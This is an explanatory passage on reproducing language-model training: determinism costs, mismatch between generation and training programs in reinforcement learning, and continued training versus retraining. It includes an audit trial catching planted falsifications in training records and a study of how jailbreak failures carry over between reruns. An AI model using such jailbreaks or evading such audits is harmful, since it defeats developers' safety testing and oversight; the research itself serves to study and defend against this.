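Deterministic operations slowed training more when the training texts were longer. For the model with 7 billion weights, they added 13% to the time per step with texts of 512 tokens, 25% with 1,024 and 50% with 2,048. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights was 77% slower with the longest texts. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%. The models scored almost the same with deterministic operations as without them.

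In a trial on the 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted three deceptions in a run of 100 steps: a false error figure, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update. An auditing program drew ten steps at random, favoring those whose records looked unusual. It accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, where the company had recorded no change in the weights but the replay showed one. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

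Such a spot check can easily miss a problem. If ten steps in a run of 200 are false, an auditor who checks ten at random has only a 41% chance of picking at least one false step. Concentrating on unusual records reduced the work of an audit by 49 to 67% when the planted fault was a wrong learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the fault was a skipped update, which left few unusual records.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

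In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during the run, so the developer can't repeat the run just by feeding in stored text again. If one token in an answer changes, the rest of the answer may change too, and so may its score. The next update then uses different data.

Language models don't normally give repeatable answers. Developers can set a model to always choose the most likely token, which in theory removes all chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice the answers still vary, even for people who run the model on their own hardware. One reason is that the software processes requests in batches. Zhu and colleagues explain that the way it splits up its sums depends partly on the batch size, so other people's requests can affect the rounding.

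Most developers also use two different programs. One is designed to generate answers quickly, a token at a time, and the other processes whole answers and computes the updates. Both calculate the probability of each token, but their results usually differ even with the same weights, because each program divides its work among the GPUs in the way that best suits its task.

Let $q_t$ be the probability that the generating program gave to token $t$, and $p_t$ the probability that the training program gives it. The mismatch is

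$$\delta_t = \log p_t - \log q_t$$

Over an answer of $n$ tokens, the two programs disagree about the probability of the whole answer by a factor of

$$e^{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n}$$

If $\delta_t$ were $-0.001$ for every token in a 5,000-token answer, the training program would assign the answer a probability about 150 times lower than the generating program did. The errors don't fully cancel out, because the generating program more often picks tokens whose probability it overestimates, which makes $\delta_t$ negative on average.

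Zhu and colleagues showed how much harm this can do by training the 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 300 steps with unmodified software. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition reached about 34% and then collapsed to 2%. A standard correction delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. vLLM's developers had also warned that reinforcement learning amplifies small numerical differences.

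### Making the two programs agree

One remedy is to make both programs add numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two reinforcement-learning runs on a model with 8 billion weights gave identical curves, though deterministic generation was about 34% slower. The settings are now available to anyone. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives instructions for a model with half a billion weights. The user removes one software library, switches both programs to deterministic mode and makes the GPUs pass their results around a ring.

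A shared order makes training much slower for larger models, because neither program can divide the work efficiently. Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of up to 91% of training speed in one such system. Their own system, Unimatch, lets each program work in its own way and changes the sums so that their order doesn't affect the result.

Unimatch does this in two ways. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results for part of the output instead of partial sums for all of it. The GPUs then put their results side by side, so they don't need to add them. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts numbers to integers before adding them. In the earlier example, the machine could count in tenths, so 100 becomes 1,000 and each 0.4 becomes 4. The sum is 1,008 tenths, or 100.8, in any order, and the machine rounds only once, at the end.

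The unit is hard to choose because it must be set before all the numbers are known. If it is too large, small numbers round to zero, and if it is too small, the total becomes too large to store. For attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, Zhu and colleagues first based the unit on a safe upper limit, but 63% of the results rounded to zero. They then used the largest value in the nearest block of text, which was almost as accurate as searching the whole text.

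In a 300-step run with Unimatch, the two programs agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion tokens the model generated. With unmodified software, they had disagreed on 88% of tokens. The model kept improving during training and finished at 36.7% on the competition.

A step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with unmodified software, and the training program's peak memory use rose by 21 to 34%. Development was a much larger burden, requiring about 43,000 lines of code for one generation of Nvidia GPUs. Any new kind of operation that adds numbers in parallel needs new code in both programs.

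Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, so the collapse could be partly due to chance, although they note that another team had found the unmodified software unstable with the same model and recipe. Like exact agreement, a combination of several corrections, started at step 200, prevented the collapse. It reached 35.8% but made each step take 35 to 47% longer.

Unimatch also doesn't make the whole run repeatable. It guarantees the probabilities but not the gradients, which the optimizer uses to compute new weights. Some gradients still depend on how the training program divides long texts among GPUs, so a developer who reran the recipe on a different number of GPUs could get different weights after the first update and different answers soon after that.

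### How far exact repetition has been shown

The public evidence covers different sizes of model at different stages of training:

| Stage | Largest model | What matched | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, different kinds of hardware | 1.6 billion weights (Donaghy and colleagues) | Single steps | About five times slower |
| Pretraining, same hardware | 540 billion (PaLM, as Zhou and colleagues recall) | Training resumed from a checkpoint | A system built for the purpose |
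| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 14 billion (Xia and colleagues) | All 300 steps | Same type of chip and same software |
| Reinforcement learning, two runs | 8 billion (LMSYS) | Training curves | Generation about 34% slower |
| Reinforcement learning, two programs in one run | 35 billion (Zhu and colleagues) | Probabilities, but not gradients | Up to 4% slower, with more memory |

The 35-billion model went through only five steps of reinforcement learning. The 300-step run used the 30-billion model.

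There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a large model twice through every stage, from untrained weights to the finished assistant, and got the same bits. There is also no public evidence of exact repetition for the current models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose training outsiders can't inspect. These companies may have deterministic systems, as Google did for PaLM. Reinforcement learning with live websites or outside services is harder to repeat exactly than any case in the table, because the developer would also have to record and replay everything the sites and services returned.

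Size alone doesn't seem to prevent exact repetition, given what Google reported for PaLM. But the developer has to arrange, before the run starts, to fix the order of every sum and save complete checkpoints. If it relies on ordinary determinism, it must also keep the old chips and software working.

A developer that only wants the old weights back can reload them. Repeating a training run exactly is useful for proving where the weights came from, finding faults, and making controlled comparisons, such as a rerun with suspect data removed.

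Developers who repeat a large recipe on new hardware therefore tend to aim for less than an exact copy. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained an open model with 7 billion weights from scratch, using Google's chips and software instead of the original GPUs and PyTorch. They had the data, code, settings, checkpoints and logs from the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI. They judged success by whether the new model matched the original on text and tests held back from training.

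## If a rerun is not exact, is the result the same model?

Two models can each answer 70% of the questions on a test correctly, while only 40% of the questions are ones that both get right. A retrained model that matches the original's average scores, as Amirkhanyan and colleagues required of theirs, may therefore behave differently in many individual cases. This matters to a developer who tested and approved the original and hopes that approval can cover the retrained model.

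### Similar scores, different answers

Average scores repeat well. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights each that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. On a common-sense test, the models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. Scores varied more on short tests. On a set of 164 programming problems, the average was 11.9% and the standard deviation was 1.75 points, or about three problems.

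Individual answers repeat less well than overall accuracy. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across most runs of the same size. They also compared the models' answers one by one using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On a test with four options per question, all chosen equally often, that would mean two models giving the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

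### 150 models from 25 recipes

These were all base models, which had not learned to refuse anything. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. They asked whether two models from the same recipe would fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with those requests.

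Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a collection of open base models for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of texts, filters and proportions. Each recipe has three models with 1 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 finished models. The post-training consisted of fine-tuning, partly on examples of refusals, and training on pairs of better and worse answers.

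Each finished model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a separate model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals. Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' failure rates across all the prompts.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

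$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the measured correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistent each model's results are from one set of 20 responses to another. With $r = 0.930$ and $\rho_a = \rho_b = 0.945$, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

That was also the average for two models with the same base model. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from two pretraining runs of one data recipe, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for models from different data recipes. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. In the recipe they examined most closely, Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between shared and separate runs at 150 and 300 million weights, and again when they used different safety examples.

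The labelling model was not very accurate. It put the average failure rate at 53%, and a correction based on human labels lowered this to 28%. If it made the same mistakes on near-identical responses from models with a shared base, it could have made those models look more similar than they were. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Models with the same base still agreed more than models from separate runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the labelling model's. The gap is unlikely to come from the labelling model's mistakes alone, although the interval around the human figure is wide (0.036 to 0.294).

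### Repeating a run from its own seed

A developer who rebuilds a model would normally keep the seed. Chang and colleagues tested this case by pretraining one of the base models twice more from its original seed. The starting weights were identical bit for bit and the data came in the same order, but the GPUs' arithmetic was not deterministic.

| What two finished models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
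| The base model and the post-training seed | 0.9999 |
| The base model | 0.985 |
| The data recipe and the pretraining seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| The data recipe | 0.814 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

The last figure is an average over all 25 data recipes, and the others come from the recipe used for the reruns. Keeping the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between the similarity of separate runs and that of models with a shared base. On harmless prompts, same-seed models agreed slightly less than models from different seeds.

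The two reruns used the same type of GPU and the same software, but their finished models correlated at 0.851, barely more than either did with the original model, so new hardware doesn't explain the difference. In a separate trial, the weights of two runs from this seed already differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of the full reruns, the weights were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

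Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same sensitivity in a more tightly controlled experiment. They trained small image-recognition networks deterministically, in pairs that were identical except for a tiny change to one network's weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks settle on different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Pretrained networks were far more stable still, although longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models.

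### What this means for partial and full rebuilds

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, rerunning only the post-training from a stored base model preserved almost all of the original model's pattern of failures. An inexact full rebuild produced a related model with a noticeably different pattern. The recipe and seed therefore cannot fully replace the stored base model unless the developer can also repeat the arithmetic exactly.

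Similarity may depend on how late the two models part. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement between models by pooling their predictions and seeing how far the error fell. (If the models agreed on everything, pooling would change nothing.) They trained small models that shared the first part of a run and then saw the remaining data in different orders. If $s$ is the shared fraction of training, the disagreement was lower than between independent runs by a proportion of roughly

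$$0.857 \times s^{0.445}$$

Disagreement was about 63% lower between models that shared the first half of their training. The formula predicts that it would be about 82% lower between models that shared 90% of their training.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over the words of a text. Agreement was 0.968 between base models and their post-trained versions, and 0.821 between models that differed only in the pretraining seed. The models with different seeds were scored on longer texts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

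The figure of 0.984 is for a partial rebuild that changes only the order of the examples. A developer who wants to remove a fault will change the data too, and even small changes late in pretraining can have delayed effects. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a model with 1 billion weights after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six branches, each trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or text about safety. After the same fine-tuning, all six scored within about one point of one another on refusals, following instructions and general ability.

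The next stage of post-training was again identical for all six, but their scores diverged. The web-text branch's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points, while the safety-text branch's fell by 24. The protection depended on the safety text coming last, and it almost disappeared when the extra text was a tiny fraction of the training before it. Two candidates with the same scores halfway through post-training may finish differently, so developers who return to an earlier checkpoint have to test the finished model.

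### How far one model's safety tests carry over

Developers often hire or train people to attack a model and record what works, which they call red-teaming. Chang and colleagues' results suggest how much of that record would still apply to a rebuilt model. Of the prompts on which one model failed at least nine times in ten, a second model with the same base also failed that often on 75%, compared with 61% for a model from another run of the same data recipe. The most effective of 91 attack methods was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a shared base, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs.

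The pattern of failures was distinctive enough to show which models shared a base. Given one finished model, the researchers always picked out the other model with the same base from among all 75 runs. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were right 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they succeeded for 24 of 50 models.

Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may "need its own red-teaming", even if its data has not changed. Red-teaming results from an earlier run are still a useful starting point. When tested on the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run of the same data recipe failed 93% as often as the first. But testers who use only those prompts will miss weaknesses specific to the new model.

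A model's average failure rate depended more on its data recipe, which accounted for 49% of the variation, than on its pretraining run (32%) or the order of its post-training examples (19%). These estimates are imprecise, with intervals of 12 to 70% for the data recipe and 16 to 59% for the run. Even so, the run mattered enough that testing one model per data recipe ranked two recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe.

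### A recipe with missing parts

Chang and colleagues had to reconstruct the original training settings before they could attempt their reruns. DataDecide is unusually open, with published data, code and checkpoints, but it didn't include the settings used to train the checkpoints. The researchers worked from an old version of the training code and from scripts published by the models' developer, the Allen Institute for AI. They couldn't match the type of GPU or the exact versions of the software libraries.

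They found ways to check much of the rest. The developer had released the initial weights, and the reconstructed code reproduced them bit for bit. They could check the order of the data because a model predicts text better just after training on it. The released models did noticeably better on the batches that should have come just before a checkpoint than they would have if the order had been wrong.

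A trial run with 150 million weights then failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Its error on every set of test texts had to stay within 1% of the original's throughout training, but on one set it differed by 4.7%. The cause could have been a wrong setting or ordinary variation between runs. The researchers trained a second copy for part of the run, and it differed from the first by about as much as the first differed from the original, so they went ahead. If training were deterministic on the original hardware and software, a single mismatch there would have shown that something in the recipe was wrong.

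Chang and colleagues had another problem when they used OLMo 2 1B to check their post-training. They started from the base weights named in its model card and repeated the published steps, but their model's pattern of failures did not match the released model's. Comparing the weights showed that the developer had started from a different branch of the pretraining. When they used the right branch, the correlation with the released model's failures rose from 0.811 to 0.949 (before correcting for noise), slightly higher than the correlation between two of their own seeds.

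Average scores did not reveal the wrong starting point. The new model's refusal rates were within 3 points of the released model's on all seven sets of prompts. A developer who relied on that model card for a partial rebuild would have loaded the wrong checkpoint, and the result would have passed a comparison of averages.

### Do larger models become more alike?

Chang and colleagues' largest models had 1 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models. They also came from a single family of pretraining runs, and only one base model was pretrained again from its own seed. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, which could amplify small differences between runs. The near-perfect agreement between models with a shared base may therefore not extend to models that receive a lot of reinforcement learning.

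Larger models do seem to agree more, but the change is slow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement falls with the number of weights $N$ roughly in proportion to

$$N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08 \text{ to } 0.20$$

A model ten times as large would therefore have 17 to 37% less disagreement between runs. If the trend continued from 1 billion weights to 1 trillion, which nobody has tested, between a quarter and a little over half of the disagreement would remain. The models' avoidable error fell faster than their disagreement, so larger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes appears to be specific to a single run.

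Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed models of up to 410 million weights through training. Early on, all the runs learned how common each word is, and their predictions became similar. Their predictions then diverged when they began to use context, even though every run was still improving. The larger models' predictions later became more similar again, but those of the smallest never did. Agreement remained poor on rare words, and was worse on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of".

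None of this measures refusals in large models. Chang and colleagues say they stayed at 1 billion weights because each of the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

### What a rerun can lose, for better or worse

A rerun may lack an ability that the original had, and the difference can be all or nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomised the last layers of a model with half a billion weights and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 different seeds. When questions made up 10% of the data, some models never learned to answer in the required format and scored close to zero, while the others learned it and scored at least as well as guessing. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time. A rerun is thus likely to keep an ability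 that the model learns easily, but it may lose one that the original barely acquired.

A rerun can also remove an accidental fault. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten training runs of a model with 410 million weights had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusual test scores. The other eight did not, so running the recipe again would probably have avoided the problem. A developer who can afford several runs could test them all and release the best.

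Rerunning an unchanged training recipe is a poor way to repair jailbreaks, however. The new model will resist some prompts known to defeat the old one, but it will have other weaknesses that the developer has not yet found, and there is no reason to expect fewer in total.

Repeating the automated part of the safety tests takes far less compute than retraining. For one of Chang and colleagues' models, pretraining took about 745 GPU-hours and post-training about 30, while generating and labelling all the responses took about two.

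## For routine updates, is continued training worse than starting again?

Developers often make a new version of a model because they have newer text to train on or a better method, even when they know of nothing wrong with the old one. Many operators would rebuild a server in that position, but experiments on language models mostly favour continued training. It costs much less than training from scratch and gives about the same result, as long as the developer mixes old data with the new. The case for starting again is strongest when methods have improved a lot since the first run.

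### Two updates in two orders

Training steps, like patches on a server, can give different results in different orders. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0. Its error on text A is $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, so training on A moves the weight towards 1. Its error on text B is $\frac{3}{2}(w+1)^2$, so training on B moves it towards −1. Each step subtracts the slope of the error multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps and is 0.1 here.

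- **A, then B.** The slope for A is −1, so the weight moves to 0.1. The slope for B is now 3.3, and the weight ends at −0.23.
- **B, then A.** The slope for B is 3, so the weight moves to −0.3. The slope for A is now −1.3, and the weight ends at −0.17.

Both runs used the same two texts once each, but their results differ by 0.06 because the first step changes the slope that the second step follows.

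Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, uses a general formula for this difference. Let $\theta_{AB}$ be the weights after training on A and then B, $\eta$ the learning rate, $g$ the slopes at the start, and $H$ the curvatures, which measure how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. For small steps,

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

In the example, this gives $0.01 \times (3 \times (-1) - 1 \times 3) = -0.06$. The difference is zero if the two texts affect separate weights that don't interact, just as the order of two independent patches doesn't matter.

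The formula applies to plain gradient descent, where halving the learning rate cuts the difference to a quarter. With AdamW, halving the learning rate only halves the difference, because the optimizer's state also changes from step to step.

Sweeney tested four language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. Two copies of a model trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, and a calculation based on the formula identified which copy had followed which order in 92% of cases. Each copy had taken only one training step per source, and the trace faded with further training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found a trace after ordinary two-stage fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to report which stage a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the names they had left out of that training.

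### What builds up on a server and in a model

A trained model therefore carries traces of its history, as an old server does. But most of what builds up on a server is unwanted, and the operator keeps the software and the customers' orders elsewhere, so wiping the server loses little.

Most of what builds up in a model is the knowledge and skills the developer paid for through months of pretraining. These exist only in the weights, and nobody can separate them from everything else stored there. A developer who starts again pays for most of the same learning twice, which is worth doing only if further training would leave the old model noticeably worse than a new one.

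### OpenAI Five and its rerun

OpenAI Five was an early large-scale test. It was a network with 159 million weights that played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned from June 2018 to April 2019, mainly by playing against itself. During those ten months OpenAI kept changing the network and the training process, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules.

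The team continued training through these changes using a method it called surgery, which it performed more than twenty times. Each time, it converted the old weights to fit the new network so that, where possible, the new network would choose each action with the same probability as before. It adopted a new version of the game only eight days before Five beat the world champions, which would have been impossible if the team had needed to start again.

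Afterwards, the team trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final code and game version. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a fifth of Five's 770. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of Five. It was still improving when the team stopped, whereas Five had levelled off at a lower skill level.

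Rerun, the one restart at the end, produced a much better player, but Berner and colleagues didn't conclude that they should have started again after every change. Rerun depended on what they had learned while training Five, so they could not have run it at the beginning. Twenty restarts would also have been wasteful. The team estimated that, at two months each, they would have taken 40 months instead of ten. The dates given for Rerun cover only 25 days, which would bring the total down to about 16 months. Twenty runs the size of Rerun would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, four times as much as Five.

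Each network was trained only once, and Five had spent much of its training on older rules and settings. The comparison therefore can't show how much of Five's disadvantage came from surgery.

### Warm starts

A warm start is training that begins from the weights of an earlier model. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it can make a model worse even when only the amount of data changes. They trained one image-recognition network on half of a set of small photographs until it had learned them, then on the whole set, and trained a fresh network on the whole set from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network classified 74.4% of new images correctly and the fresh one 78.0%.

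Some settings removed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting again, because the network forgot most of what it had learned in the first round. Ash and Adams's better remedy, "shrink and perturb", was to multiply every weight by a number below 1 and add a little random noise before each new round. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can also close the gap, although too high a rate can make training unstable.

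In language models, the benefit of a warm start depends on how much training follows. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) started larger models from the weights of smaller ones. They shrank the old weights to 40% of their value, filled the new positions with zeros and added noise. This worked better than Net2Net, which, like OpenAI's surgery, keeps the model's outputs unchanged at the start, so the larger model doesn't have to begin by behaving exactly like the smaller one.

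The warm start saved training time most reliably when the new model was twice the size of the old one. When the new model was too much larger than the old one, a fresh model learned just as fast. The advantage was greatest with fewer than 20 training tokens per weight and shrank as training went on. Mallik and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion weights on at most 30 tokens per weight. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per weight. If the trend holds that far, a developer training a larger model for that long has little reason to start from a smaller one's weights.

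### Losing the ability to learn

Continued training may also gradually make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Forgetting is a separate problem, in which the network loses what it learned before. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network on five categories, then added five more at a time, up to 100, while still training it on the old ones. After each addition, they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same categories.

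At first, earlier training helped the continued network do better. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its units had become almost inactive. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at every step eliminated the drop in accuracy.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk, using PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for Five. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, even though its surroundings hadn't changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time.

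Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated this for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. They discarded the copy, so the main model was never trained on Vietnamese.

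Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. In the larger models, earlier training first made Vietnamese easier to learn, and the later decline was fairly small. For a model with $P$ weights, the decline began after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.827}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size thus delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that it would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both are far larger than any model in the experiment.

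*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had already reported results that fit these predictions. The team fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterward it scored over 2% worse on several standard tests, about as low as a checkpoint with half as much training. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

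Starting again may not avoid this problem. A fresh model trained once on all the old and new text may process as many tokens as the continued one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of their smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, and these declined too. After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, the model with 27 million weights was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test. When the languages came one at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

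The original training recipe also affects how well a model learns from later training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. On six kinds of reasoning task, the best results after fine-tuning came from base models trained with values of 0.3 to 1.0, rather than the usual 0.1, even though some of those base models had been worse at predicting text before fine-tuning. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights. A developer who expects to keep updating a model may therefore want a different recipe from one who only wants the best base model today.

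### What replay achieves

A model that trains only on new text forgets some of the old. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the earlier training data into the new. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with full retraining in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained models on 300 billion tokens of English, then raised the learning rate back to its earlier peak and continued with 300 billion tokens from another English collection or 200 billion of German, including the replayed text. For full retraining, they trained models on both collections from the start.

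The table gives the average prediction error on old and new text, where lower is better.

| Model and new text | Continued without replay | Continued with replay | Retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights, English | 1.99 | 1.89 (5% replay) | 1.87 |
| 405 million weights, English | 2.47 | 2.37 (5% replay) | 2.35 |
| 405 million weights, German | 2.34 | 1.75 (25% replay) | 1.75 |

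Updating the model took half as many tokens as retraining for English and 40% as many for German. The largest updated model's small disadvantage came entirely from the old text, where its error was 1.79 compared with 1.72 for the retrained model. On the new text its error was slightly lower, at 2.00 compared with 2.02, so it showed no sign of the harm that Ash and Adams found. One possible reason is that their network went through its photographs hundreds of times, while language models often see most of their text only once.

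Ibrahim and colleagues' main comparison covered a single update, but a commercial model may need many. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested a long series of updates using 114 collections of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first collection, then updated it 113 times with about 3 billion tokens each. Half of each update was new text and half was replay. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, spaced roughly two years apart in the data.

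The continued model used 440 billion tokens, and the seven retrained models together used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. On web pages kept out of training, the continued model matched the retrained series on older text and did better on current text. The comparison favored the continued model because the retrained models could be up to two years out of date, and even the last of them had seen only 220 billion tokens. When Li and colleagues limited the continued model to 220 billion tokens, it did worse than the retrained series on older text. Matching the series therefore required extra training, which used some of the tokens saved by not retraining.

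Retraining also kept a small lead on a set of 22 general tests, averaging 50.6 compared with 49.3 to 50.1 for the continued models that used replay. The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay improved results on the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened them on the documentation for PyTorch, which is newer and was changing faster.

Short tests can make replay look unnecessary. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) compared chains of 13 updates with and without replay. Through the fourth update, the researchers couldn't tell the two chains apart. By the thirteenth, the chain without replay scored 37.5, hardly better than the 35.0 for never updating. The chain that replayed everything scored 52.5, one with half as much replay scored 51.8, and a fresh retrain scored 46.4. These were updates to a precomputed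 memory, so the scores may not carry over to a whole language model, but the late drop is a reason to be careful with studies of one or two updates.

Later work has made replay more useful. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), old and new examples compete for a place in training, so the amount of replay rises as the model begins to forget. This worked at least as well as fixing the share of replay in advance. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. In the best case, the model learned as much as it would have from 1.87 times as much new data without replay.

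Replay, like retraining, requires the developer to keep the old training data. If the developer has lost it or had to delete part of it, continued training is still possible, but the risk of forgetting is greater.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers can also do a partial rebuild for each release, starting from a checkpoint saved late in pretraining instead of from the finished model or random weights. They add the new text at that point.

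Resuming pretraining from the finished model is awkward because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run so that the weights settle. If the rate stays low, the model learns slowly, but raising it again makes the model forget more. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest keeping the rate constant for most of pretraining and saving a checkpoint before lowering it. To make a release, the developer copies the checkpoint, lowers the rate over a short final period and then does the post-training. Pretraining on the next batch of text can resume from the saved checkpoint.

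DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something similar in 2024. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 from before the learning rate fell and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay. The new model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

Repeating the later stages of training can take little compute compared with pretraining. Instella-MoE's mid-training used only about 1.4% as many tokens as its pretraining, and post-training one of Chang and colleagues' small models took about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining it. A developer who uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning would save a smaller share of the total by repeating only the later stages.

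Because each release starts from before post-training, the side effects of five rounds don't build up in the sixth model.

An earlier checkpoint can give a better finished model than the latest one, as it did in Springer and colleagues' tests of OLMo-1B. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that leaving out the final reduction in the learning rate also helps later fine-tuning. Developers with the resources could fine-tune several saved checkpoints and compare the finished models.

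Google has documented both fresh starts and continued training. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Three months later, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes every later model in the family the same way, and its summary for Gemma 4, a family of open models, describes the same pattern. "Based on" could mean that Google started from the finished model or from an earlier checkpoint.

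### What several releases cost

Suppose a developer's first pretraining run costs 100 units, and each later release adds new text equal to a tenth of the original data. The model stays the same size, so the cost of pretraining depends only on the number of tokens. Suppose also that continued training and retraining from scratch produce equally good models, and that post-training and testing cost the same either way.

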